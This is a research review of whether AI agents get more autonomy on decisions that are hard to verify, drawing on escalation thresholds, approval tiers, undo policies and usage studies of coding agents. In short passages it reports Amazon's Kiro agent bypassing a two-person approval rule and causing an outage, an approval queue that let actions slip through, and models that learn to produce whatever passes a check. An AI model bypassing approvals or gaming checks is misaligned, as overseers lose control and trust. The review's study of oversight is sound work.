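The idea that checking a solution is easier than finding one often comes from computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Most researchers believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to verify. Wentworth observes that this covers only problems already selected for being easy to check.

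He offers a counterexample in which checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but computer scientists proved long ago that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

The most practical reply in the comments under the post is that a person who delegates work does not have to accept every submission. If a contractor returns a program that nobody can follow, the customer can ask for a simpler one. One commenter compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches high. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

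Checking works less well if the producer is trying to mislead the checker, because a result that looks simple may still contain a hidden flaw. Another reply in the discussion is that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. Likewise, investigators can often detect fraud with little effort if they are not expected to detect all of it. A commenter responds that a meaningful chance of catching each fraud may be enough for delegating to AI. That would be reasonable for suitcase refunds, but not for an action that could cause a disaster the first time it went wrong.

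Much of the disagreement concerns two different checks. Confirming that a program has a particular security flaw is usually easy once a person or an AI system has pointed it out, but confirming that the program has no flaws is much harder. A team could fix every flaw an AI system reported and still not know whether any remained.

Other commenters argue that whoever produces an answer should supply evidence with it. It is hard to tell that a number has two huge prime factors, but easy to verify if the producer also supplies the factors. No general method can decide whether a program computes what it should, but checking a written proof that it does is routine. The retailer could require its agent to attach the courier's record to every refund for a lost parcel. This would make some unusual requests easy to check, but it would not help with the suitcases, because no document settles the fair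 price.

Verifier's law applies only to tasks that are easy to verify, so it is compatible with Wentworth's objection. But the objection makes the law less reassuring, because the law doesn't specify how much of an organisation's work is easy to verify. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that this question is behind a deeper disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Whether people can delegate most work depends on whether most work is easy to check.

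Even when checking is easier than doing the work, it can also fail because there is too much to check. Martin Monperrus notes that AI can now produce a full scientific paper in minutes, while each submission still takes a reviewer hours. He concludes that verification needs to be automated when production is this fast. Mathematics has Lean for this, but most fields have nothing as reliable.

### From checkable work to other work

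Developers may train an agent on checkable tasks, but nothing confines it to those tasks afterwards. The same language model can fix software and decide refunds. Verifier's law could therefore make the original worry worse, if organisations see agents succeed at checkable work and then trust them with work that is harder to check.

Training an agent on verifiable rewards does not guarantee that anyone can verify its later work, even in the same field. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that the agent can check while working on them from problems that only someone with extra information can check. A coding task that comes with tests is the first kind. A competition mathematics problem with a known answer is the second, because checking it requires an answer key, which is available during training but not when a user asks a new question.

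Kim also suggests that an agent can create its own checks for parts of a problem. In the suitcase example, it could confirm the purchase date, the price of the set and the damage in the photograph. Only the division of the price would then depend on judgement. The manager would have less to review, but that step would be just as hard to verify.

Training might carry over usefully, since planning, careful reading and correcting mistakes help with most work. But if the model has learnt to produce whatever passes, it might carry over badly to work that only a tired manager checks. The experiments on unusual retail decisions from 2025 and 2026 do not show which effect is larger. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues trained applied some of what they learnt from one exception to others, but they learnt it from people's answers instead of automatic checks. Borkakoty and colleagues did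 not compare models before and after training.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after training with verifiable rewards, on decisions that are hard to check. Someone would have to score those decisions. Researchers can use cases whose answers they have hidden from the model, or pay experts to spend far longer on each case than a company would. Both methods measure how well the training transfers to decisions that people can judge with enough effort, so the results may not extend to decisions that nobody can judge.

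A company faces the same problem with less time and money. Suppose the retailer's agent is right in 97% of the 350 exceptions that are easy to verify. On the 150 hard ones, it would make four or five mistakes a month at the same accuracy, but 45 if it were right only 70% of the time. A manager who can check only the easy cases would see the same record either way.

The boundary between the two kinds of case may move. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that as language models get better at verification, other knowledge work will be checked much as proofs are checked with Lean and code with tests. He imagines documents with a checklist of which models have confirmed that the facts are accurate and the logic is consistent. These checks could catch a wrong purchase date or a mistake in the suitcase sums, but for the fair price they would add only another model's opinion.

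## The view that the overlap depends on how the system is designed

A third view holds that what an organisation lets an agent do with a hard-to-check case is a design decision. An agent can choose its own steps on an unusual case and still need someone's approval before it acts. The first two views don't settle this question, since they concern which work agents are useful for and which work they become good at.

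*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a running system that works this way. It helps scientists carry out large computations on shared computers. Coding agents plan the work and diagnose failures themselves, but they act with the user's identity and privileges, and approval controls cover any action that changes something. The paper's case studies show that the controls operate as intended, but not how well users judge the actions they approve.

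### Deciding whether to use an agent and what it may do

Arora and colleagues propose rejecting agents whose outcomes nobody can verify. This proposal is part of an Agency Justification Record, which a team completes before choosing an agent over simpler software. The record has six criteria, most of which should hold. The paper's hypothetical hospital discharge agent meets all six.

| Criterion | How the discharge agent meets it |
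|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the number or order of steps in advance | The work spans several systems and is "exception-heavy" |
| The information is unstructured or ambiguous | The agent has to interpret clinical notes and insurers' letters |
| The task involves acting in other systems | The agent works across patient records and insurers' systems |
| Someone can detect poor progress before harm occurs | Staff can see the state of the medication checks, whether the discharge is complete and whether a clinician has signed off |
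| The team can limit the harm | Nothing becomes final without a clinician's approval |
| The agent beats the current process by a margin set beforehand | The target is a cut of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes |

Four conditions rule out an agent however many criteria it meets: a fixed workflow already does the job, nobody can verify the outcomes, the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or the team wants several agents only because the design looks neat. Arora and colleagues also reject an agent for routine code review, because the rules are explicit and a single prompted model would do. If organisations followed the record, they would therefore give agents only the exceptions that someone can check.

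A second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sorts an approved agent's actions into three tiers. The agent may take autonomous actions without review, needs a person's approval for advisory ones, and may never take prohibited ones. The discharge agent may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to a patient, or change a standing medication order.

The policy also says when the agent must stop, for example when chart data has been missing for two hours. If the part that handles medication and the part that handles insurers produce conflicting results, the agent has to pass the conflict to a clinician.

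Discharging a patient is high-stakes, so the agent avoids the third disqualifying condition only because clinicians keep the riskiest actions for themselves. This design shifts the burden of verification to the clinicians, whose sign-off counts in the record as evidence of progress. Sign-off is easy to observe, but it shows only that a clinician approved the discharge, not that the discharge was right. If both the agent and the clinician overlook a dangerous combination of drugs, the hospital's records will still show a complete, approved discharge.

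The sixth criterion provides more independent evidence because it compares medication errors with a clinical audit. But a trial of 90 episodes provides little evidence about rare cases. An exception that arises in one discharge in 100 has a 40% chance of never appearing in the trial (0.99⁹⁰). Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners about the framework but have not yet tested it on real projects.

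### When escalation reduces errors

An agent in the advisory tier needs approval for every action of a certain type. With escalation, the agent decides most cases itself and hands over those it is likely to get wrong. Escalation relies on selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. Answering fewer cases usually means fewer errors among the answers. A related method, learning to defer, sends the remaining cases to an expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that this method trains the system's predictions and its rule for deferring together.

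Suppose the refund agent is confident about 400 of its 500 monthly requests and would get 4% of them wrong. It would get 20% of the other 100 wrong. If it decided everything, it would make 36 errors:

400 × 4% + 100 × 20% = 16 + 20 = 36

If it escalates the 100 doubtful requests to reviewers who get 12% of them wrong, the total falls to 28. If the reviewers get 30% wrong, it rises to 46. The 16 errors on the requests the agent keeps are the same either way, so the change depends only on the escalated requests:

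errors avoided = escalated cases × (agent's error rate on them − reviewers' error rate on them)

Escalation therefore reduces errors only if reviewers err less than the agent on the escalated cases. Reviewers' accuracy on ordinary requests can overstate their accuracy on difficult ones. A retailer that tested its staff on a random sample and found a 5% error rate would expect 21 errors in total, but would get 46 if the staff were wrong on 30% of the difficult requests.

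The averages can also hide a better choice of cases to escalate. Say 50 of the doubtful requests are long disputes over several orders, where the agent errs on 10% and tired reviewers on 18%. The other 50 involve damaged goods, where the agent errs on 30% and reviewers on 6%. Escalating all 100 still gives 28 errors, but escalating only the damaged goods gives 24. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) proves more generally that when people can review only a limited number of cases, they should get those where the machine's expected loss exceeds theirs by the most.

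This rule can give a machine the cases that people find hardest. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), an algorithm for choosing antibiotics learnt to decide the cases where clinicians did worst and leave the rest to them. The researchers could show that this helped because they knew the outcome of every treatment option. Without that information, a hospital could not tell whether an algorithm outperformed its doctors or merely disagreed with them.

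### Whether agents know when to escalate

Reviews also cost money. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the point at which an agent should ask for help. If it acts, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the cost of an error. If it escalates, the cost is the reviewer's time. So it should escalate when

chance of being right < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

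With a $5 review and a $20 error, the threshold is 75%. This formula treats the person's answer as correct. If reviewers can also be wrong, escalation is worth its cost only when

agent's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error > cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

In the refund example, reviewers who err on 12% of the 100 requests prevent eight mistakes. At $5 per review, preventing each one costs $62.50, so escalating a doubtful $40 refund would waste money even though the reviewers are more accurate.

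DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans and spotting abusive comments. They told each model how often a simple statistical rule was right about similar cases, then asked it to act or escalate. GPT-5 mini acted more often than not once that figure passed about 53%, while GPT-5 nano, from the same family, did so only above about 91%. When given no figure, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and type of case, judging by how often they escalated.

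Training fixed much of this. A small model that learnt to work through the cost calculation made almost no mistakes about when to escalate, even on a type of task it had not been trained on. But it relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without that figure, the model made up its own and chose correctly about 84% of the time. An organisation can supply the figure for common loan applications, but not for a request unlike any it has seen, when the agent needs it most.

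Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested whether a threshold on agents' stated confidence could determine which of their answers should go to a clinician. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured after a scan. When one right and one wrong answer from the same system are compared at random, the right one has the higher confidence only about 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with 50% by chance.

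Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but to reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 29.6% of Sonnet's answers and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. No clinician actually reviewed these answers. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, and noted that the cases sent for review may be harder than the rest. Sonnet would still have met the target with reviewers who were right 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Luna needed 89%, so it would lose its approval if reviewers were slightly less accurate than assumed.

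### Undoing mistakes instead of preventing them

An organisation that cannot check a decision beforehand may still be able to reverse it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces this idea to the saga pattern, a 1987 database method that pairs the steps of a long transaction with steps that compensate for them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes of agent action and suggest a policy for each.

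| Class | What recovery requires | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing changed | Act |
| Restorable | Someone saved the earlier state, the agent's user can restore it, and nobody outside has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
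| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

Many refunds are near the bottom of this table because *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts completed financial settlements as irreversible. The retailer could move some of them up by holding each payment for ten days while the warehouse inspects the returned item.

Someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. Suppose a wrong $80 refund costs $5 to cancel if someone notices in time and the full $80 otherwise. If staff notice half of the wrong refunds in time, the average loss per wrong refund is $42.50. If they notice one in ten, it is $72.50. Being able to reverse an action can therefore replace checking it beforehand only if a later check is likely to find the error.

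Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the saved copy. In all eight tests, this erased the other person's work. A more careful method kept the later work, but a person had to resolve conflicting edits to the same line. Classifying actions by how hard they are to undo also takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the pair's draft list, and in most of the other cases Sufi rated the action harder to undo.

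The classes also did not reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that involved no attack, and found that their system would have required approval 1,904 times. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have required it 1,895 times. Few agents can undo much in any case. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes rollback as the rarest capability it examined, and undoing outside effects such as payments as rarer still.

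### Learning from later outcomes

Later outcomes can also show whether an agent should have more freedom. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority for one type of action at a time, based on its record with that type. Hundreds of successful service restarts, for example, are no evidence that an agent can safely change passwords.

The record has to connect each outcome to the original decision. If the warehouse finds three weeks later that a customer sawed the wheel off a suitcase, that should count against the agent's decision to approve the refund. The record also has to include corrections. A manager might approve every refund an agent proposes, but only after changing the amount on a third of them. Her approval rate would be 100%, but the agent would pay the wrong amount on a third of the refunds if it acted alone.

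Jarmak warns that an agent's record on rare cases may never be long enough. To be 95% confident that the agent errs on fewer than 1% of one type of request, the retailer would need to see it handle about 300 in a row without a mistake. At two requests a month, that would take more than 12 years, and someone would have to know the right answer to every request. Jarmak therefore recommends permanently requiring human approval for irreversible actions with serious consequences, however good the agent's record is.

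### Turning exceptions into rules and tests

A retailer can turn a recurring exception into a rule. The first time a customer returns one suitcase from a set, a manager has to work out the refund. By the tenth time, the retailer could decide to charge the separate price of the items the customer keeps and refund the rest of the payment, which gives $40 in the earlier example. It could then add that request to the agent's tests, with $40 as the reference answer.

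Jarmak keeps a similar list for a coding project and records the kind of incident each prohibition prevents, so that people can test the prohibition and remove it once the danger has passed. Jarmak has not measured whether the list helps. As Jarmak reports, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that more general instruction files did not improve coding agents' success, even though the agents followed them, and that the agents cost about 20% more to run with the files.

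New rules also change which cases are left for the agent. Suppose 300 of the retailer's 500 exceptions belong to ten recurring types, and the other 200 are all different. If 100 of those 200 are hard to check, they make up 20% of the agent's work. Once rules settle the 300 recurring requests, the same 100 make up 50%. A company could therefore fit the claim better after improving its system, even though its agent makes no more hard-to-check decisions.

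Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, apply a similar idea to failures that happen while an agent is running. They drew 36 types from 55 earlier studies, including ambiguous goals, outdated memories and tools that do not respond. Their system works in four steps:

1. A classifier identifies the type of failure.
2. The system looks up a prepared response in a registry.
3. It applies the response, which covers the immediate fix, whether the task should continue, and how to repair any damage.
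4. If that fails, it investigates the cause further or passes the problem to a person or another agent.

Zhou and colleagues ran only one test, using a coding agent whose instructions included adding a reviewer to a proposed change. The agent tried to edit a protected file, and GitHub, which hosted the code, rejected the edit. Retrying could not help, so the researchers traced the rejection back to the agent's plan and told it not to edit protected files. On the second attempt, the agent created a text file asking the reviewer for comments. The researchers counted this as a success, even though the reviewer was a made-up account that could never reply.

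They designed the failure themselves and did part of the system's work by hand. Their registry is also fixed, and they did not test it on new types of failure. More importantly for the claim, the process began with an error message. A refund of the wrong amount produces none, so this kind of system would have nothing to respond to.

### What these designs leave unchecked

None of these studies tested a complete design on real exceptions and counted the mistakes that got through. Controls can also fail in ways that a system diagram does not show. Jarmak built a queue that held certain agent actions for human approval, but an audit later found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing, so actions could proceed without approval. Only field data can show how often agents in everyday use stop to ask.

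Even a design that works perfectly leaves some decisions unverified, such as whether to send home a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses or keep her in hospital for two more days. The case is too rare for a rule, specialists may judge it no better than the agent, and nobody can undo the harm if she collapses at home. Her later health would not show whether the decision was right, because nobody would know what would have happened under the other choice.

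The hospital can still forbid the agent to make that decision and leave it to a doctor. The case then no longer supports the claim, because the agent has no autonomy over the decision, but the doctor's decision is just as hard to verify. An organisation that is willing to pay for people's time can always reduce an agent's authority, even when it cannot obtain a way to check the result.

The system also has to recognise which cases need the restriction. An agent might mistake the suitcase request for an ordinary return and pay $80 with 99% confidence, and no confidence threshold would catch the error. Jarmak recommends that people also review a sample of the cases that no monitor flagged. If the retailer checked 20 of the 400 requests its agent kept, the sample would contain fewer than one of the 16 errors on average and would have a more than 40% chance of containing none.

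## Where agents now work with the least supervision

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that people were involved less often in agents' complex work than in their simple work. This would support the claim that agents gain autonomy where their decisions are hardest to verify if complex work is also harder to check, but Anthropic didn't measure how hard the work was to check.

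### What Anthropic measured

The study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface for software developers. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into whole tasks. The study also uses 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which show whole tasks but are nearly all in software.

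Anthropic staff could not read the underlying records because of privacy constraints, so Claude classified them. It found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on minimal-complexity tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of those on high-complexity tasks, such as finding unknown security flaws or writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run).

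Both figures probably overstate human involvement. When Anthropic validated the method, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even if nobody is directing the agent, for example when the agent moderates users' messages. If Claude made this mistake equally often at both levels of complexity, the true gap is wider than 20 percentage points. The gap would disappear only if Claude had missed about 60% of the unsupervised calls on simple tasks and none on complex ones, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

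### Signs of closer supervision

However, the study also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the agent's own questions increased faster. About 35% of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to seek approval for an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

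Experienced users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets the figures the same way. Another possible reason for the extra interruptions is that experienced users attempt harder tasks.

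Watching an agent works only if the user can recognise its mistakes. A developer may notice that an agent is editing the wrong file, but a manager who watched the refund agent pay $80 for one suitcase from a set would not notice the mistake.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent, which is consistent with verifier's law. But each call is counted separately, so a programming job with 200 small edits counts 40 times as much as a refund that takes five calls. Software's share of whole tasks may be smaller.

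Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. The low share of irreversible actions also depends on the study counting actions rather than tasks. If an agent reads 124 files and then emails a customer in each task, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, even though every task includes one.

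### Complex work can be easy to check

Anthropic offers two explanations for the lower human involvement on complex tasks, and neither depends on how hard the work is to check. One is that approving every step becomes less practical when a task has more steps. If so, agents gain freedom on long tasks whether or not anyone can verify the result. A five-step refund, by contrast, would stay supervised even if nobody knew the right amount.

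The other possible explanation is that complex tasks come mainly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom in general. This alone could produce the whole difference. For example, new users might be involved in 90% of their agents' calls and experienced users in 60%, however complex the task. If experienced users accounted for 10% of calls on simple tasks and 77% of calls on complex ones, overall involvement would be 87% and 67%, the figures Anthropic reported. Anthropic could not test this because it cannot see how experienced the users of its public interface are.

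The study's examples of complex tasks also show that complex work can be easy to check. Developers can test a compiler by running the programs it produces and comparing the results with the expected ones. They can confirm a security flaw by showing that an attack works. Tests will not find every bug in a compiler, but they give developers much more evidence than a manager has when she reviews the suitcase refund.

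The 67% figure is therefore compatible with opposite patterns of supervision. Suppose 800 of 1,000 calls on complex tasks were easy to check and 200 were hard.

| Hypothetical pattern | Easy calls with a person involved | Hard calls with a person involved | All calls with a person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People focus on what is hard to check | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |
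| People focus on what is easy to check | 600 of 800 (75%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 670 of 1,000 (67%) |

For these calls, the tendency version of the claim is true if people focus their oversight on what is easy to check, and false if they focus it on what is hard to check. We cannot tell from Anthropic's data which pattern is closer to reality.

People may also review an agent's finished work without overseeing its individual actions. If a developer let an agent write a compiler unattended and then ran thousands of tests on it, nearly every tool call would count as unsupervised despite the thorough testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its customers may review agents' work later in ways its data don't record.

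### Other data on coding agents

Anthropic's figures cover only its own models, and outside data on how often Claude Code asks for help differ from them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%), the reverse of what Anthropic found. The developers were early adopters and may not be typical. The figures also do not separate simple tasks from complex ones, so the agent may still have asked more often when the work was harder.

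Users in the same data pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when they wrote it themselves. But code from sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it, though the projects may have differed in other ways. An automatic scanner found these weaknesses in code that developers had already saved to their projects, so even work that is easy to check can go unchecked.

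Other developers give an agent a task and return when it has finished. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from GitHub's coding agent. Nobody intervened in 58% of them. Developers added no changes of their own to 62% of the pull requests they accepted without intervening. The agent was free to choose its steps, but developers decided whether to accept the result. These figures do not show how carefully anyone read the changes.

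Developers seem to step in mainly when an agent departs from what they asked for. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers can recognise a misunderstanding without much expertise because they know what they asked for, but that knowledge doesn't help them find a subtle security flaw.

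*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, reports that how closely they oversee agents varies with risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. How hard the result is to check isn't one of those factors, although it may influence trust. Some products let a second AI system decide which actions need attention. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that users were interrupted in about 7% of chats in such a mode at Cursor, which makes a code editor.

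Agents are also taking on larger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request to OpenAI's agent Codex would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

At OpenAI, the median employee ran Codex for 2.5 hours on one day in June, but employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only watching would have less than seven minutes for each hour of agent work, so such users have to rely mostly on checking results. Running time measures how long agents work unattended, not which results anyone could check.

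### Whether agents do more for weaker reviewers

Evidence from coding suggests that agents have more freedom when reviewers are more competent, contrary to another of the claim's predictions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rates how well each user understood the task. An expert's prompt led to about 12 agent actions, compared with five for a novice's. The pattern appeared in every kind of work the study examined.

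Users with more expertise also more often had what the study calls a "verified success", meaning that they achieved their goal and the record contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Sessions with users of intermediate or higher expertise met this standard 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The method may explain part of this link, because the study judged expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify.

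In a typical session, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When Claude also did most of the planning, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with about eight when the user controlled the details.

### Office work, customer service, finance and health

The evidence outside software is less complete. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* reports that business processes and operations made up 33.4% of sessions with the company's agent for office work, content creation 16.4%, and software development only 8.7%. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* puts the sample at more than one million sessions and lists common tasks such as writing reports, building checklists and preparing presentations. Much of this work is routine, which counts against the idea that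 organisations turn to agents mainly for exceptions. No automatic test can show that a report is good, but the person who asked for it can read it before using it.

Office workers are also taking up coding agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) says that they make up about 20% of Codex users and that their number is growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Johnston and colleagues found that, in organisations outside OpenAI, the average engineer got 26.8% of their AI-generated text and code from Codex instead of ChatGPT, compared with 1.9% for legal staff. This gap fits the view that agents spread first where results are easy to check.

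But that lead can disappear quickly, as Codex use among OpenAI's own staff shows. In January 2026, departments such as legal and recruiting hardly used Codex. Usage there rose to about 20% by early April and then to about 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions to encourage it. Legal work probably did not become much easier to check in that time, so agents may be adopted later where work is hard to check, but still be adopted. Adoption doesn't necessarily mean less supervision, though, because an employee who drafts a contract with Codex may still read every line.

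*The Delegation Divide* (2026) looks at what agents could do, rather than what they do now. AI models rated 18,796 task descriptions and judged only 2.4% suitable for full delegation. The occupations with the largest shares of these tasks included typists, data entry clerks, receptionists and contact centre salespeople. Their tasks are digital and have a stated goal, and someone else accepts the result. If companies followed these ratings, the most autonomous agents would mostly do clerical work that someone can inspect.

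In Anthropic's February study, Claude rated groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Agents that sorted customer service requests, for example, scored above 6 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency scored 7.7, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored only 3.2 for autonomy and a fairly high 4.4 for risk.

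In these examples, agents don't consistently have more autonomy when their work is harder to check. Monitoring whether computer systems are running scored 8.0 for autonomy and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, though people can easily check both. Retrieving the right patient's record is also easy to check, but agents had little autonomy in doing it. Most of these groups appear in the study because their scores were extreme, so they are weak evidence about typical agents in these fields.

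Formal approval can also hide how much freedom an agent has. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve proposals as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than the company's policy indicates. It recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the retailer's manager spent three seconds approving each of 500 refunds, a study like Anthropic's could count all 500 as having human involvement.

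### What the AI Agent Index shows about disclosure

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what companies had made public about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. They did not test the agents. They classified autonomy using Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are defined by the user's role. The user directs the work as an operator at level 1, then becomes a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer.

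The Index checks eight items of safety information for each of 30 agents, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. Companies had published nothing on 135 of the 240 items.

| Type of agent | Number in the Index | Usual autonomy level | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
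| Business workflow agents | 13 | 3–5 once deployed | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Chat assistants have the least autonomy and disclose the most, which resembles the claimed pattern, but three types of product are too few to establish a trend. Browser agents also disclose slightly more than business agents despite having at least as much autonomy, and business customers may receive information that the public does not. The main problem is that safety information about a product doesn't show whether a customer can check its individual decisions. A retailer could buy an agent with no published safety tests and still verify every refund the agent pays for a lost parcel.

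In the AI Agent Index, the more autonomous agents were more likely to disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The Index's *Further Details* reports such disclosures for only four of the 13 agents with the highest autonomy, but Staufer and colleagues list none for the other 17. Quoted alone, the first figure could easily be mistaken for evidence that autonomy and weak checking go together.

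Approval requirements in these products mostly depend on risk. Command-line coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, and some browser agents ask before logging in or making a payment. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a customer record changes, can act without it. Like the handover conditions OpenAI recommends, these requirements don't depend on how hard a decision is to verify, which is different from how risky it is. For example, a large payment to a known supplier is risky but easy to verify.

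### The missing measurement

To test the claim, researchers would need to score autonomy and verifiability on the same decisions. Methods exist for scoring each one separately. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) includes a scale for how easily a job task can be verified, from 1, where the few qualified experts disagree, to 10, where a program can check the result. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, which is separate from Anthropic's study, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it.

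Anthropic's study of expertise comes close to testing whether agents gain autonomy where their decisions are hardest to verify, because it records both who made the decisions in a session and whether there is hard evidence of success. It would be useful to know whether sessions in which Claude made most of the decisions have less of this evidence. Even then, missing evidence may only mean that nobody ran the tests, not that the work was hard to verify.

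Incident reports can't replace this measurement. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents and found all 12 of their failure types at both low and high autonomy. The reports rarely recorded what approval the agent had needed, and even a stated requirement may not have worked. In one case, Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Incident reports also include only failures that somebody noticed, so they leave out the undetected mistakes that the claim is about.

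A direct study could record, for a random sample of an agent's decisions, whether the agent chose its own steps, whether anyone approved the action, and how long the agent had been running unattended. Experts who did not know these facts would then judge how hard each decision was to check, for example by testing whether two experts independently reached the same verdict. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks with low verifiability need either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. The study would show whether organisations provide that oversight or simply trust the agent.

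The sample would also have to keep unusual cases. Anthropic's system excludes groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, so a kind of decision that arises at just one or two companies would never appear in its results.

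## How rare exceptions are and who knows the right answer

Companies handled exceptions long before they had AI agents, and researchers have measured how often exceptions came up and how employees settled them. Strong and Miller published a particularly detailed account in 1995. They studied one of the 100 largest companies in the United States, which built large, expensive electronic systems to order and processed about 100,000 orders a year.

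### A manufacturer where every order needed manual work

The company wanted software to do most of the processing. Once a salesperson had entered an order, the software assigned each component to a production plant and chose a shipping month. But the company also employed 100 order processors to check and correct the results. Strong and Miller interviewed six people who knew the process well, observed the work for eight days, and analysed company records of about 1,000 orders.

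They identified eight major types of exception. Every order had at least one, because the software chose only the month of production and a person had to choose the week. Between a quarter and half of orders had a component assigned to the wrong plant, because the company had opened and merged plants over the years and nobody had yet rewritten the software to match. Three types affected only 1% or 2% of orders, but even 1% of 100,000 orders a year is about four cases every working day, enough for staff to develop a routine.

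| Exception | Share of orders | How staff found the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No production week | 100% | They consulted the month's production schedule |
| Component assigned to the wrong plant | 25–50% | They compared the order with a diagram of the product |
| Wrong or incomplete list of components | 10% | They asked the salesperson, who might ask the customer |
| Request for priority treatment | Capped at 10% | They judged from experience who deserved it |

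Most of these exceptions were easy to check. For example, the software didn't account for the rule that components in the same cabinet had to come from the same plant. Order processors had to read every line of every order to find these mistakes, but they could do so fairly quickly because they knew what kinds of mistake the software made.

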